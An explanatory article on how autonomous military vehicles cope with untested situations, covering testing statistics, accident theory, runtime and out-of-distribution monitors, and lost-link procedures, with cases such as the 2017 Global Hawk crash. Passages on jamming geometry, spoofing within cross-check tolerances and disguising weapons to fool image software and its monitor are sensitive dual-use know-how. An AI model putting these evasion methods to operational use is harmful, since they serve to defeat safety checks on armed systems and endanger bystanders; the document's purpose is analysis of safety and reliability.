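# How autonomous military vehicles handle situations they were not tested for: withdrawal, return to human control, and learning from incidents

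## What counts as an unanticipated situation, and why can testing not remove it?

An autonomous military vehicle is an aircraft, boat, submarine or ground vehicle that has no crew on board and does part of its work without step-by-step orders. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, defines autonomy as a machine's ability to carry out a task without human input, through the interaction of its programming with its surroundings. By April 2017, SIPRI had recorded 381 systems with such functions, some in service and some under development.

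Armed forces want autonomous vehicles partly because radio contact is unreliable in war. In *Autonomous Systems*, a volume of essays they edited for NATO, Williams and Scharre count continued operation without communications among the advantages of autonomy. The same volume acknowledges that present machines lack the robustness and flexibility of human intelligence. This limitation matters because a vehicle is most likely to be on its own where people understand the conditions least.

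Engineers describe the limits of an autonomous military vehicle by its tested envelope, the range of conditions in which trials have shown it to work. An unanticipated situation is a combination of conditions that neither the designers nor the testers provided for. Many systems have a fallback, a simpler behaviour such as stopping or turning back, which takes over when the normal behaviour can no longer be trusted.

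In a hypothetical case, an army sends an uncrewed reconnaissance vehicle to watch a road junction outside a village. The vehicle is tracked, the size of a small car and armed with a machine gun. Its operator sits 10 kilometres back, watches the video and must approve every shot. Before reaching the junction, the vehicle enters a jammed area. The video freezes, orders stop arriving, and the satellite position drifts and then disappears. The vehicle drives on using its stored map. At the junction, a farm tractor is towing a burnt-out armoured carrier, and a dozen people are walking behind it, some with long poles over their shoulders. The developers had tested the image software on tractors, armoured carriers and groups of people on foot, but never on all three together. The software labels the scene as an armoured vehicle with infantry, with a high confidence score.

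### Three kinds of surprise

Some surprises come from a known condition that nobody tested. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a study for the think tank Center for a New American Security, describes eight American F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific. Their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international date line, and the air force nearly lost the aircraft. Scharre's source is a retired general's account on television. This kind of oversight is the easiest to fix, because a test of the known condition would have caught it.

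The scene at the junction, by contrast, is a new combination of tested conditions. Something similar happened at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011. According to Scharre, the plant could withstand an earthquake, could start diesel generators if it lost grid power, and had 30-foot walls against flooding. The earthquake cut the grid power and also raised waves of more than 40 feet, which swamped 12 of the 13 generators. The flood exceeded the plant's design limit, so this was not purely a new combination of tested conditions, but the damage came from losing the main supply and the backup together.

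Other situations are unanticipated because nobody had thought of them. Examples can only come from the past, since an event described in advance has already been anticipated. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles in flight. Its satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds, which apparently nobody had planned for, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false. Risk analysts place such events at the far end of a curve that plots the number of deaths against probability. *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA* concedes that only "some black art" could assemble the full list of events needed to draw that curve.

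Whether a situation is unanticipated also depends on the machine. A scene can look ordinary to a soldier and still lie outside the envelope, because image software finds mathematical regularities in pixels and makes mistakes that people would not. SIPRI describes an experiment in which researchers altered a picture of a lion so slightly that people could not see the change, and the software relabelled it a library. A test team that relies on what looks strange to its members will therefore miss some important cases.

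### What jamming removes

A jammer transmits noise on the frequency to which a receiver is tuned. A radio signal's strength over open ground falls with the square of the distance, so a transmitter's position matters as much as its power. If an enemy jammer is one kilometre from the vehicle and the operator's equally powerful transmitter is ten kilometres away, the noise reaches the vehicle a hundred times stronger than the orders.

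A receiver on the vehicle picks up orders from the command link. Video and status reports travel back on the return link, whose receiver is at the operator's end or on a relay aircraft or satellite. A jammer beside the road may therefore block the orders but not the video, and a jammer near the operator may do the reverse. In the invented case, the enemy has cut both links.

The effect of losing the command link depends on how the army has arranged human control. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for approval before each action, so it holds its fire if the link is lost. With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless the person watching intervenes, so it keeps going without the link. With a human out of the loop, nobody can supervise or stop the machine. Scharre measures the danger of a failure by the damage a machine can do before a person corrects it, and jamming the command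 link delays that correction for as long as the jamming lasts.

If only the return link fails, the operator can still order the vehicle to stop, but has no picture to base the order on and no confirmation that the vehicle obeyed. An operator who approved a shot in that state would be guessing.

Satellite navigation is the easiest of the three to jam, because its signals come from satellites some 20,000 kilometres up and arrive very faint. Without it, the vehicle must estimate its position from its own movement, and small errors add up. An error of 2 per cent of the distance travelled comes to 100 metres after five kilometres, enough to put the vehicle on the wrong side of a boundary it must not cross or take it off its route home. Some radios also take their timing from the satellites, so losing the satellite signal can bring down a radio link that was not itself jammed. Spoofing, which replaces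 the true signal with a false one, is harder to notice because the receiver continues to report a position, but an incorrect one.

The good safety record of drones in the campaigns of the early 2000s is little guide to how they will perform where an enemy is jamming their signals. Haider (2014), in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems in Contested Environments*, a study for NATO's air power centre, points out that allied forces had flown their recent missions in permissive airspace, where they expected no vigorous air defence.

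### The arithmetic of testing

Suppose ten conditions describe the vehicle's surroundings (light, dust, slope, traffic and so on) and each can take five values. There are then 5^10, or 9,765,625, possible combinations. A test team running ten field trials a day would need almost 2,700 years to try each one once. An eleventh condition with five values would multiply the total by five.

Testers can avoid running every combination on such a list by choosing trials so that every pair of values occurs together at least once. For ten conditions, this takes a few dozen trials. These trials catch faults caused by two conditions together, but the scene at the junction depended on three: the tractor, the carrier and the people. Simulation can cover more combinations. At one run per second, a computer would finish all 9,765,625 in about four months, but with twenty conditions instead of ten it would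 need about three million years. A simulator also contains only what its builders put into it, so it leaves out events nobody had thought of.

The software can also contain faults. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases reduced to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines of code, so even at the lower rate it would have between 2,000 and 10,000 errors, though many would no doubt be harmless.

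A test team can estimate how often the vehicle fails instead of trying to cover every combination. A simple statistical rule applies when the vehicle has not failed yet. If the chance of failure in one trial is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The team wants enough trials that a vehicle with this chance of failure would pass them all only 5 per cent of the time, so it sets (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, n is very nearly 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a paper for surgeons, credits this "rule of three" to the Canadian statistician Hanley, who published it in 1983.

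| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed | Time at ten trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 1 month |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 10 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 8 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3,000,000 | 820 years |

A single failure during testing raises the number of trials required from about 3/p to about 4.7/p. A change to the software is a worse problem, because the results of earlier trials may no longer apply to the changed machine.

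The rule guards against taking a clean run of tests as proof that a vehicle will never fail. The best single estimate of the failure rate after such a run is zero, as Bland observes in *Detecting a single event*, but a failure may still occur later. The opposite mistake is to treat the upper limit as if it were the rate. Suppose a new vehicle completes 30 trials without a failure, which gives a limit of about 10 per cent, while an old one is known from long service to fail 5 per cent of the time. A commander who compares the two numbers will keep the old vehicle, even if the engineers have sound reasons to expect a failure rate of 1 per cent from the new one. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends openly including such prior knowledge in the calculation, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". That is good advice where prior knowledge exists,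 but there may be very little about what an enemy will try next.

### An opponent who adapts

The rule of three holds only if the trials and the missions have the same mix of conditions, which is doubtful in war. Holland Michel (2021) warns in *Known Unknowns*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), that autonomous systems will not always perform in use as they did in testing. Developers struggle to collect representative data because conflict is harsh, changeable and adversarial.

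An opponent can choose the mix of conditions the vehicle meets, which is worse than just making the mix unfamiliar. Suppose exactly one of the 9,765,625 combinations makes the vehicle fail. If every combination were equally likely, a mission would have about a one in ten million chance of meeting the bad one, and no affordable programme of trials would find it. An enemy who learns which combination it is can stage it every day, raising the failure rate to near certainty even though the vehicle has not changed and every trial result remains true. Scharre calls this behavioural hacking, which means exploiting a machine's predictable behaviour to trick it, and it doesn't require breaking into the machine's computers.

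Vehicles also don't fail independently. A hundred vehicles with the same software have the same weakness, so a trick that works on one works on the rest. Scharre contrasts this with human error, because soldiers make plenty of mistakes, but thousands of them are unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way at once.

Armies can and should hire people to play the enemy in tests, since a clever team will find weaknesses that random trials miss. But this produces only a list of the tricks that the team thought of in the time it had, and no formula can convert that list into a failure rate.

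### Normal accidents and the high-reliability reply

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents will escape every test, even when there is no enemy. He was writing about systems that are both complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways nobody has mapped, and tightly coupled, meaning that there is no slack between parts, so a fault spreads before anyone can step in. In such systems, he argued, small failures will sooner or later combine into a large one.

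His main case was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which Scharre retells. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. The emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed on their line, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. A relief valve opened as it should but then stuck open, and its indicator failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the stuck relief valve.

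Scharre applies the argument to weapons, using the American Patriot air defence system as his example. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18. Radio interference had probably produced a false missile track. The crew switched the battery from standby to ready, not realising or not remembering that in automatic mode this amounted to an order to fire. The missile hit the F/A-18, which was nearby, for reasons army investigators could not establish. The scale of the operation also contributed, because 60 deployed batteries and 41,000 coalition sorties created millions of occasions for a very unlikely error.

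The reconnaissance vehicle could fail in the same way, without any obvious malfunction. Its position estimate drifts, so the stored map places it outside the village, where the software rates civilians as unlikely. That rating raises the confidence score on the wrong label. When the link returns, the operator receives a high-confidence identification and a slightly wrong position, with no indication that the position error contributed to the misidentification.

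UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) warns that backups added as a precaution can themselves cause accidents, because each adds parts that may interact unnoticed and because people take more risks when they believe a backup will protect them.

Researchers on high-reliability organisations interpret the record differently. Aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants run dangerous operations daily with fewer accidents than one would expect, and these researchers attribute this to habits that others can learn. People in these organisations treat small faults as warnings, distrust easy explanations, rehearse constantly, and leave decisions in a crisis to whoever is closest to the problem. Dekker argues in *From threat and error management to resilience* that nobody can train an airline crew for every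 variation of every problem, so training should give confidence that the crew will cope with problems not yet known.

The two schools contradict each other less than their slogans suggest. Perrow's theory predicts that accidents will happen but not how often, so a long period without accidents cannot refute it. The high-reliability researchers make claims about the rate, and these have considerable support; even Scharre accepts that nuclear power and space travel have become safer since the 1970s. The schools disagree more sharply about learning. In a comparison by the political scientist Scott Sagan, which UNIDIR reproduces, the high-reliability school believes in learning by trial and error, while the normal-accident school holds that denial of responsibility and faulty reporting cripple it.

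But the high-reliability reply relies on the habits of people on the spot, and nobody is with the autonomous vehicle at the junction. UNIDIR doubts that a culture of reliability among operators will be enough for machines that work largely out of their sight. It adds that safety competes with other military aims, since a commander may order radio silence to preserve surprise and so cut the link even without enemy action.

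Careful people can still prepare the vehicle before it leaves and decide what to do after it returns. While it is out, if the software detects that something is wrong, the vehicle can withdraw from the junction to a place where contact is possible. It can also ask a human to decide, which requires a working link and a person with enough time and information to judge the scene. Whatever happens at the junction, the army can record it and learn from it, so that the next vehicle's tests include a tractor towing a burnt-out carrier.

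## Can the machine tell that it is outside what it was tested for?

The reconnaissance vehicle at the junction will stop, turn back or call for help only if something on board triggers that response. The trigger is usually a runtime monitor, software that checks during operation whether the system is still within stated limits. The simplest monitors compare two numbers, while the most ambitious estimate how unusual an image is. Engineers can trust the simple monitors far more, but a scene like the tractor and the burnt-out carrier requires an ambitious one.

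### Limits on stated conditions

Engineers first list the ranges of speed, slope, temperature and light level in which the vehicle was tested. A monitor raises an alarm when a reading falls outside one of these ranges. It can check the sensors in the same way, for instance by counting the satellites the navigation receiver picks up or timing the gap since the last camera image. These rules are short and explicit, so engineers can verify them one by one.

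The monitor calculates how large the position error may have grown, because the vehicle can't measure the error without knowing its true position. If the position estimate drifts by up to 2 per cent of the distance travelled and the limit is 50 metres, the alarm comes after 2.5 kilometres without satellite navigation, even if the actual error is smaller.

A limit covers only conditions that somebody listed and that an instrument measures. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) monitored software that finds the runway in a camera image during landing. Their list of permitted conditions included clear daylight without fog or rain. Their data gave the aircraft's position and tilt for each image but not the weather, so their monitor could enforce only the limits on position and tilt. Similarly, the vehicle at the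 junction is within its limits for speed, slope and light, but no instrument on board detects whether a tractor is towing an armoured carrier.

### Cross-checks and the Global Hawk crash

A cross-check compares two estimates of the same quantity from different sensors. For example, the vehicle can work out its movement from its tracks and also from satellite signals. If the two results differ by more than a set tolerance, at least one is wrong. This exposes a crude spoofing attack that shifts the reported position by 500 metres in a second, but a patient enemy can stay inside the tolerance. If the software accepts differences of up to 2 per cent of the distance travelled, a false signal that shifts the position sideways by 1 per cent of that distance will usually pass, and after five kilometres the vehicle will be 50 metres off course.

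When two sensors disagree, the disagreement alone does not show which one is wrong. A third sensor lets the software reject the reading that differs from the other two, provided that two sensors don't fail in the same way.

An aircraft can be lost when a cross-check gives no warning. On 21 June 2017 a contractor crew was flying a Global Hawk, a large high-altitude reconnaissance drone, across California after a wing repair. According to the U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2018), the drone carried four navigation units, two made by Kearfott and two by Litton. When all four had data of the same quality, the central computer chose among them in a fixed order, with the Kearfott units first. The pilot had switched off both Kearfott units after take-off, as the procedure required, which left one Litton unit in charge and the other running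 as a backup. Defense Daily reported that two units on and two off was the normal configuration.

The Litton unit in charge then began to report, falsely, that the left wing had dropped.

| Seconds after the first false reading | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 | The computer rolls the aircraft to the right to correct the supposed tilt |
| 5.5 | The aircraft is at about 152 degrees of roll, close to upside down |
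| 17 | The aircraft regains roll control, but its speed keeps rising |
| 23.5 | The speed reaches the most that the instruments can show |
| 34 | The structure probably fails |

Nobody was hurt, but the air force lost an aircraft worth $79 million. The other three units had been working normally throughout, including the two that were switched off. The active Litton unit's data therefore differed from the faulty unit's, which was enough to justify an alarm even if it could not show which unit was right. The board concluded that the navigation system never detected the false data. This is hard to reconcile with the board's timeline, where an entry at 3.1 seconds lists one unnamed navigation component as "confirmed as outlier". In any case, the aircraft kept following the false data. Tests on the faulty unit and others of its type did not reveal what had gone wrong.

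The board found that the aircraft would have flown on accurate data if the Kearfott units had been on, because a Kearfott unit would have been the primary source. That is true, but it depends on which unit failed. A fixed ranking works well when a unit stops altogether. But a unit that keeps sending wrong but plausible data can remain the primary source unless comparison with the other units exposes the error.

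Detecting a problem doesn't always save the aircraft either. In November 2013, a Reaper drone crashed into Lake Ontario after its satellite and inertial navigation failed and invalid data about its tilt reached the autopilot. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *System Malfunctions Led to Reaper Crash*, the ground crew had begun the emergency checklist, but the aircraft had become uncontrollable.

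### Measuring how strange a picture is

Limits and cross-checks cannot assess the content of a scene, so engineers use out-of-distribution detection, which estimates whether an input differs from the software's training data. That difference is only a proxy for whether the software will handle the input correctly, because image software can succeed on an unfamiliar scene and fail on a familiar one.

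The method that needs the least computation uses the confidence score. The image software calculates a raw score for each label it has learned, raises the number e to the power of each score, and divides each result by their total to get percentages that add up to 100. Raw scores of 6 for "armoured vehicle with infantry", 2 for "farm traffic" and 1 for "empty road" give the first label 97.6 per cent. The monitor raises an alarm if the highest percentage falls below a threshold, such as 80 per cent.

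These percentages only compare the known labels with one another. Raw scores of −4, −8 and −9, which would suggest that nothing fits, also give 97.6 per cent. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network trained only to separate trucks from cars, which may confidently label a dog as a truck because some features happen to match. The method may also raise a false alarm when a familiar vehicle at dusk fits two labels equally well and so gets a low percentage.

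Another method uses features, the list of numbers to which the network reduces each image just before it assigns a label. Developers record the average features μ for each label and the spread Σ around those averages. For a new image with features x, the monitor calculates the squared distance (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) to the nearest average and raises an alarm if that distance is large. With a single feature, the unsquared distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean.

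The weakness is that training does not reward a network for learning features that do not help it separate its training labels. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A randomly chosen dog image got a larger distance than a randomly chosen familiar image 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, so it placed the dogs among the cats. In larger networks, keeping only the most informative features improved detection by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best features for one kind of novelty were poor for another, so developers who don't know what the vehicle will meet cannot choose them in advance.

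Developers can also train several networks from different starting points and measure how far their answers differ. Training pushes the networks toward the same answers on familiar images but not on strange ones, so disagreement suggests that an image is unfamiliar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a survey, includes a planner for autonomous vehicles that uses such a group, called an ensemble. But networks trained on the same images can all give the same wrong label. Li and colleagues conclude that neither ensembles nor larger models solve the underlying problem, since they still learn only to separate known labels. An ensemble of five also needs roughly five times the computing of a single network, which is a burden on a vehicle the size of a small car.

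Conformal prediction turns any of these strangeness scores into an alarm with a known false-alarm rate. Developers set aside, say, 999 familiar scenes and record their scores. When a new scene arrives, the monitor counts how many of the 999 scored at least as high, adds one, and divides by 1,000. If the result is 0.02 or less, the monitor raises an alarm. As long as new familiar scenes come from the same mix as the 999, no more than 2 per cent of them will trigger the alarm.

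The guarantee covers only false alarms, not how many strange scenes the monitor will catch, which depends on the underlying score. It also no longer holds if the mix of scenes changes, for example if developers collected the 999 scenes in summer and the vehicle goes out in snow.

### What recent experiments found

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on 2,212 computer-generated images of landings on 79 runways that the software had not seen in training. The first monitor enforced the permitted geometry. The second measured brightness, colour saturation, edges and a statistical measure of detail in each image, and rejected images with values at the extremes of the training data. The third rejected detections when the network's internal values fell outside the ranges recorded for correct detections. The figures below are percentages of all images.

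| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Permitted geometry | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Image statistics | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Network's internal numbers | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Together the monitors caught about half of the errors, but they rejected 40.8 per cent of all images to do so. Rejecting that many at random would have caught 40.8 per cent of the errors. The error rate among the images they accepted was 17.7 per cent, only slightly below the 20.2 per cent for all images. Compared with random rejection, the monitor of internal numbers did better, catching almost twice as many errors for the same number of images rejected.

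Monitors can probably perform better than these results suggest. Dario and colleagues chose simple methods to illustrate a way of combining monitors, and they counted a detection as wrong unless it closely matched the runway's outline. Some of the "correct results rejected" came from outside the permitted geometry, where rejecting them was the right policy. They still judge the loss of usable results too high for safety-critical use.

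They then degraded the images with fog, blur, brightness and noise. Under the heaviest noise, the runway software failed on 81.6 per cent of images, and the monitor of image statistics sensibly rejected all of them. The monitor of internal numbers caught failures on only 4.7 per cent of images, presumably because the noise had disrupted the network it relied on. In heavy fog, the monitor of image statistics rejected 95 per cent of images, even though the runway software still got 71 per cent right. Under a medium "frosted" blur, the same monitor rejected few images. It caught errors on 6.0 per cent of all images and missed errors on 32.7 per cent.

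Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for such degraded images because they are rare in practice. That may be reasonable for airliners, but army vehicles routinely operate in dust and smoke.

Results from road traffic are similarly mixed. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) tests a monitor for software that predicts how nearby vehicles will move. The monitor uses gradients, which measure how strongly a network's error responds to small changes in its internal values, and flags motion as unfamiliar when the gradients are large. It detected collisions almost perfectly in a highway simulation. On another set of driving data, it detected turns in one direction better than in the other, apparently because the data were skewed.

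Results also fail to carry over from one version of the software to the next. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on each of 56 image networks that had the same architecture but different training, using eight sets of unfamiliar images. No detector was best in every case. Detection improved as the networks became more accurate, but got worse when advanced training pushed accuracy beyond the usual level. An army that installs a more accurate version of its image software may therefore weaken the monitor, and will have to test the two together again.

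### Why most alarms are false

Even a far better detector could raise mostly false alarms, because novel situations are rare. Suppose that 1 hour of operation in 1,000 is novel, and that a detector flags 95 per cent of novel hours and 2 per cent of ordinary ones. Over 100,000 hours, it would flag 95 of the 100 novel hours and 1,998 of the 99,900 ordinary ones, so only about 4.5 per cent of its 2,093 alarms would be real. If it flagged 20 per cent of ordinary hours, false alarms would rise to 19,980 and the real share would fall to about 0.5 per cent.

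At least half of the alarms would be real only if the detector flagged no more than about 1 in 1,050 ordinary hours. With the 2 per cent detector, only 5 of the 97,907 hours without an alarm are novel, so the absence of an alarm is reassuring. But an operator who answers 2,000 false alarms may well stop taking alarms seriously.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on where the vehicle is. Near an active enemy, perhaps 1 hour in 20 is novel. The same detector would then flag 4,750 novel hours and 1,900 ordinary ones, so 71 per cent of its alarms would be real. A commander could reasonably set the vehicle to react to a single alarm near the front and to require more evidence on a supply road.

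Developers often quote error rates per image, which can make a detector look much better than it is. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent per image means 720 false flags every hour. If a single flag triggered an alarm and errors were independent, limiting false alarms to 2 per cent of hours would require a false-flag rate of about 1 in 1.8 million images. In practice errors cluster, and a monitor can wait until most images over several seconds are flagged before it raises an alarm. This filters out many false alarms but delays the response, and the Global Hawk was almost upside down after five and a half seconds.

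### What a detector can learn in principle

Developers of a detector have examples of familiar scenes but none of the novel scenes it must catch. Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), asked when any training method can succeed without such examples. Let α be the share of novel inputs in operation. The risk of a detection rule is (1 − α) times its error on familiar inputs plus α times its error on novel ones. They call detection learnable for a given collection of possible worlds if, as the number of familiar examples grows, some training method gets as close as one likes to the lowest achievable risk in every one of them.

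They proved that this is impossible if the collection includes every possible world, because a familiar situation and a new one can look the same. If a covered trailer on a road can be either harmless farm traffic or something the developers never considered, the best rule depends on how common each one is, and familiar examples don't show that.

Even without overlap, a detector can fail, because any finite set of training images leaves gaps and a novel scene may lie in one of them. Fang and colleagues found that detection can work in some cases, notably when novel images differ clearly from the training images in both subject and style. They advise designing different detectors for different settings and not expecting one to work in all of them.

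Later work has refined this result without overturning it. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the impossibility proofs to the measure on which the dogs scored 0.537. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxed the requirement, requiring only that some number of examples eventually be enough, even if nobody can state that number in advance. It showed that a lack of overlap still does not guarantee success, which disproved a conjecture in the 2022 paper.

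They also showed that detection becomes learnable if every novel input lies more than some fixed distance from every familiar one. A detector can then accept any input within that distance of a training example and flag the rest. It catches every novel input, and false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill in the familiar region. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that standard test sets may have properties of this kind, which would explain why detectors do better in experiments than the theory seems to allow.

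The scene at the junction probably has no such gap. Each of its parts was familiar from testing, so the whole scene may lie close to familiar ones. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a trade-off between catching novelty that resembles the training data and catching novelty that looks nothing like it, so tuning a detector for close cases like this one would make it worse at catching the other kind.

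### When the enemy makes the strange look ordinary

*GradPCA* (2025) proves that every detector does no better than guessing on some kind of novel input. This worst case matters more to armies than to car makers because an enemy can choose what the vehicle meets.

One way an enemy can cause errors is to alter an image invisibly, as in the case where software relabeled a lion as a library. Dario and colleagues classify such attacks as errors on familiar data, because the altered image can still resemble the training images. A monitor of image statistics may therefore miss it. A monitor of the network's internal numbers is more likely to catch it, but an enemy who has captured a vehicle can test a disguise against both the monitor and the image software, adjusting it until both accept it.

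A simple covering such as a tarpaulin can also fool the machine. If soldiers hide a rocket launcher under hay so well that the camera image could equally be of a real hay wagon, they have created the overlap that Fang and colleagues describe. More training images or a better scoring method will not help, because the image does not contain the information needed to tell the two apart.

The enemy can also set off the alarm on purpose. If burning tyres reliably make a scene look strange, and the vehicle turns back when it meets a strange scene, a few tyres will keep it away from the junction. Raising the alarm's threshold would make this harder, but the vehicle would also miss more situations it was not tested for.

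A better defence against disguise is to add a different kind of sensor. A thermal camera may show a hot engine where the ordinary camera shows only hay, and the contradiction sets off an alarm. The enemy then has to hide the heat as well as the shape. Each added sensor makes deception harder, but it also causes more false alarms, because the sensors have more ways to disagree when nothing is wrong.

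## What can it do when the link is jammed, and when is withdrawal the right choice?

An uncrewed vehicle that loses contact with its operator follows a lost-link procedure, a set of instructions stored on board before it left. The procedure runs until contact returns or the vehicle ends its journey safely. Drone makers and operators have each written their own procedures, so two aircraft that lose contact in the same place may behave quite differently. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, a summary of a graduate project, points out that this makes them harder for air traffic controllers to predict.

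The procedure matters most where an enemy is trying to cut the link. In a US Army thesis, *The Vulnerabilities of Unmanned Aircraft System Common Data Links to Electronic Attack*, Yochim (2010) warned that the drones of that time depended on an uninterrupted signal, which an enemy could disrupt.

### From a silent radio to a stored plan

The procedure starts with a timer on board the vehicle. The operator's station sends the vehicle a short message several times a second, and each message resets the timer. If the timer reaches a set limit, the software treats the link as lost. It treats any shorter gap as an ordinary dropout, such as one caused by the vehicle passing behind a barn.

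A longer time limit for declaring the link lost reduces false declarations but lets the vehicle travel further without supervision. As an invented example, suppose a vehicle drives at 5 metres per second and has 100 ordinary dropouts a day. If their lengths follow an exponential distribution with an average of 3 seconds, the share that lasts longer than t seconds is e^(−t/3). A 5-second limit would then produce about 19 false declarations a day, and a 10-second limit about 4. A 20-second limit would produce roughly one every eight days, but the vehicle would drive 100 metres before reacting to a real loss.

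Civil aviation has not yet settled how long a command link may be interrupted, and armies set their own limits. According to the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has been developing performance requirements for command links that include a maximum length of interruption. IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, reports that an ICAO commission recommended postponing the first international rules for operating remotely piloted aircraft to November 2030.

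Once the timer has run out, the vehicle tries other channels, such as another frequency, a satellite or a relay drone. It can also cut the amount of data it exchanges with the operator. Live video takes millions of bits per second, but an order to stop fits into a few bytes. If a radio spreads one bit over the time and bandwidth it would otherwise use for a thousand, the receiver gets a thousand times as much energy from that bit. This would more than offset the jammer's hundredfold advantage in the earlier example. The operator might then be able to order a retreat, but could not judge the scene at the junction without video.

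If no channel works, the vehicle waits for a set time to give the operator a chance to fix a fault at the other end. A ground vehicle stops, preferably under cover, while an aircraft circles. The vehicle then carries out its stored plan, which may depend on where it lost contact. For example, it might turn back if it lost contact before a certain bridge and continue if it had already crossed.

The procedure also needs a rule for when contact returns. If a vehicle at the edge of a jammed area resumed its task as soon as it received a message, it could repeatedly drive forward, lose the link, retreat and regain it. A sensible rule is that the vehicle resumes its task only after the link has been steady for perhaps a minute and the operator has then given a new order.

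### Six things the plan can say

| Option | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Time, fuel and a place to hide | The jamming continues, or the enemy finds the vehicle |
| Retreat to the last point of contact | A record of the route and of where the link worked | The jammer has moved, so the link no longer works there |
| Return to base | Fuel for the whole journey and a reliable position | The vehicle gets lost, meets an ambush or alarms its own side |
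| Land or stop for good | A clear surface | The vehicle blocks a road, hits someone or falls into enemy hands |
| Continue the task | Software that can finish without help | Nobody can correct a mistake |
| Destroy itself | A charge and a trigger that works only when it should | A false alarm wastes the vehicle, or the blast hurts bystanders |

The simplest option depends on the type of vehicle. A tracked vehicle can stop almost anywhere, but an aeroplane has to keep flying until it reaches a place to land. A boat will drift if its engine is off.

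The last point of contact is often only a short way back, because a jammer's signal weakens quickly with distance. Suppose the jammer in that example is directly ahead of the vehicle. After the vehicle retreats three kilometres towards the operator, the jammer is four kilometres away and the operator seven, so the noise has fallen from 100 times the strength of the orders to about three times. A radio that can work through noise ten times as strong as its signal would regain contact after about 1.6 kilometres. Hills and buildings complicate this, so a record of where the link worked is more useful than a formula.

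Self-destruction is the most drastic way to stop an enemy from capturing a vehicle and testing disguises against its software. Erasing the software and encryption keys gives much of the same protection without an explosion, and lets the army recover the vehicle if the alarm was false.

### How air traffic controllers coped

Lost-link procedures also affect the people who have to keep other traffic out of the vehicle's way. In *UAS Contingency Management*, Fern, Rorie and Shively tested several procedures in a NASA simulation with 12 retired air traffic controllers. The controllers handled busy traffic over Southern California and one drone, modelled on the Predator and flying at 110 knots.

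In runs where the drone lost its link, it turned for home after one minute or after eight, or kept to its planned course with a small change of altitude. In other runs, it made an emergency landing because of low oil pressure or had no problem. At 110 knots, a drone flies about 27 kilometres further along its original course during an eight-minute wait.

The procedures made no statistically significant difference to safety, workload or the flow of traffic. On average, aircraft came too close to each other 0.83 times per run when the drone turned back after one minute and 0.46 times when it made an emergency landing. The controllers clearly liked it best when the drone kept to its course and least when it made an emergency landing, and they preferred the later turn to the earlier one.

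The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the choice of procedure doesn't matter, because an experiment with 12 people can easily miss a real effect. Fern and colleagues are also cautious, because they never ran the traffic without a drone for comparison and the controllers were unusually skilled. Regulators had also agreed to most of the procedures beforehand because those procedures caused little disruption.

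Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues tried a different approach for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American civil aviation regulator, in *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements* (2019). They added lost-link routes to the published charts that pilots and controllers already use for departures and arrivals. Ten working controllers then handled simulated traffic around Oakland, California, and all ten considered the charts a viable way to communicate the routes.

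The controllers found lost links easiest to manage when an arriving drone continued its planned approach. They had the most trouble when a drone landed against the flow of traffic. In those runs, the drone had lost its link while following a route chosen for the forecast wind. The wind then shifted and the airport reversed its runways, but nobody could change the drone's plan. The controllers held other aircraft on the ground, and about 20 departed per run, compared with about 26 in the other arrival runs.

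When a departing drone flew one circle before returning, aircraft came too close to each other five times in total, compared with eight when it returned directly. These numbers are too small to show that circling is safer, and the controllers ranked it as slightly harder to handle.

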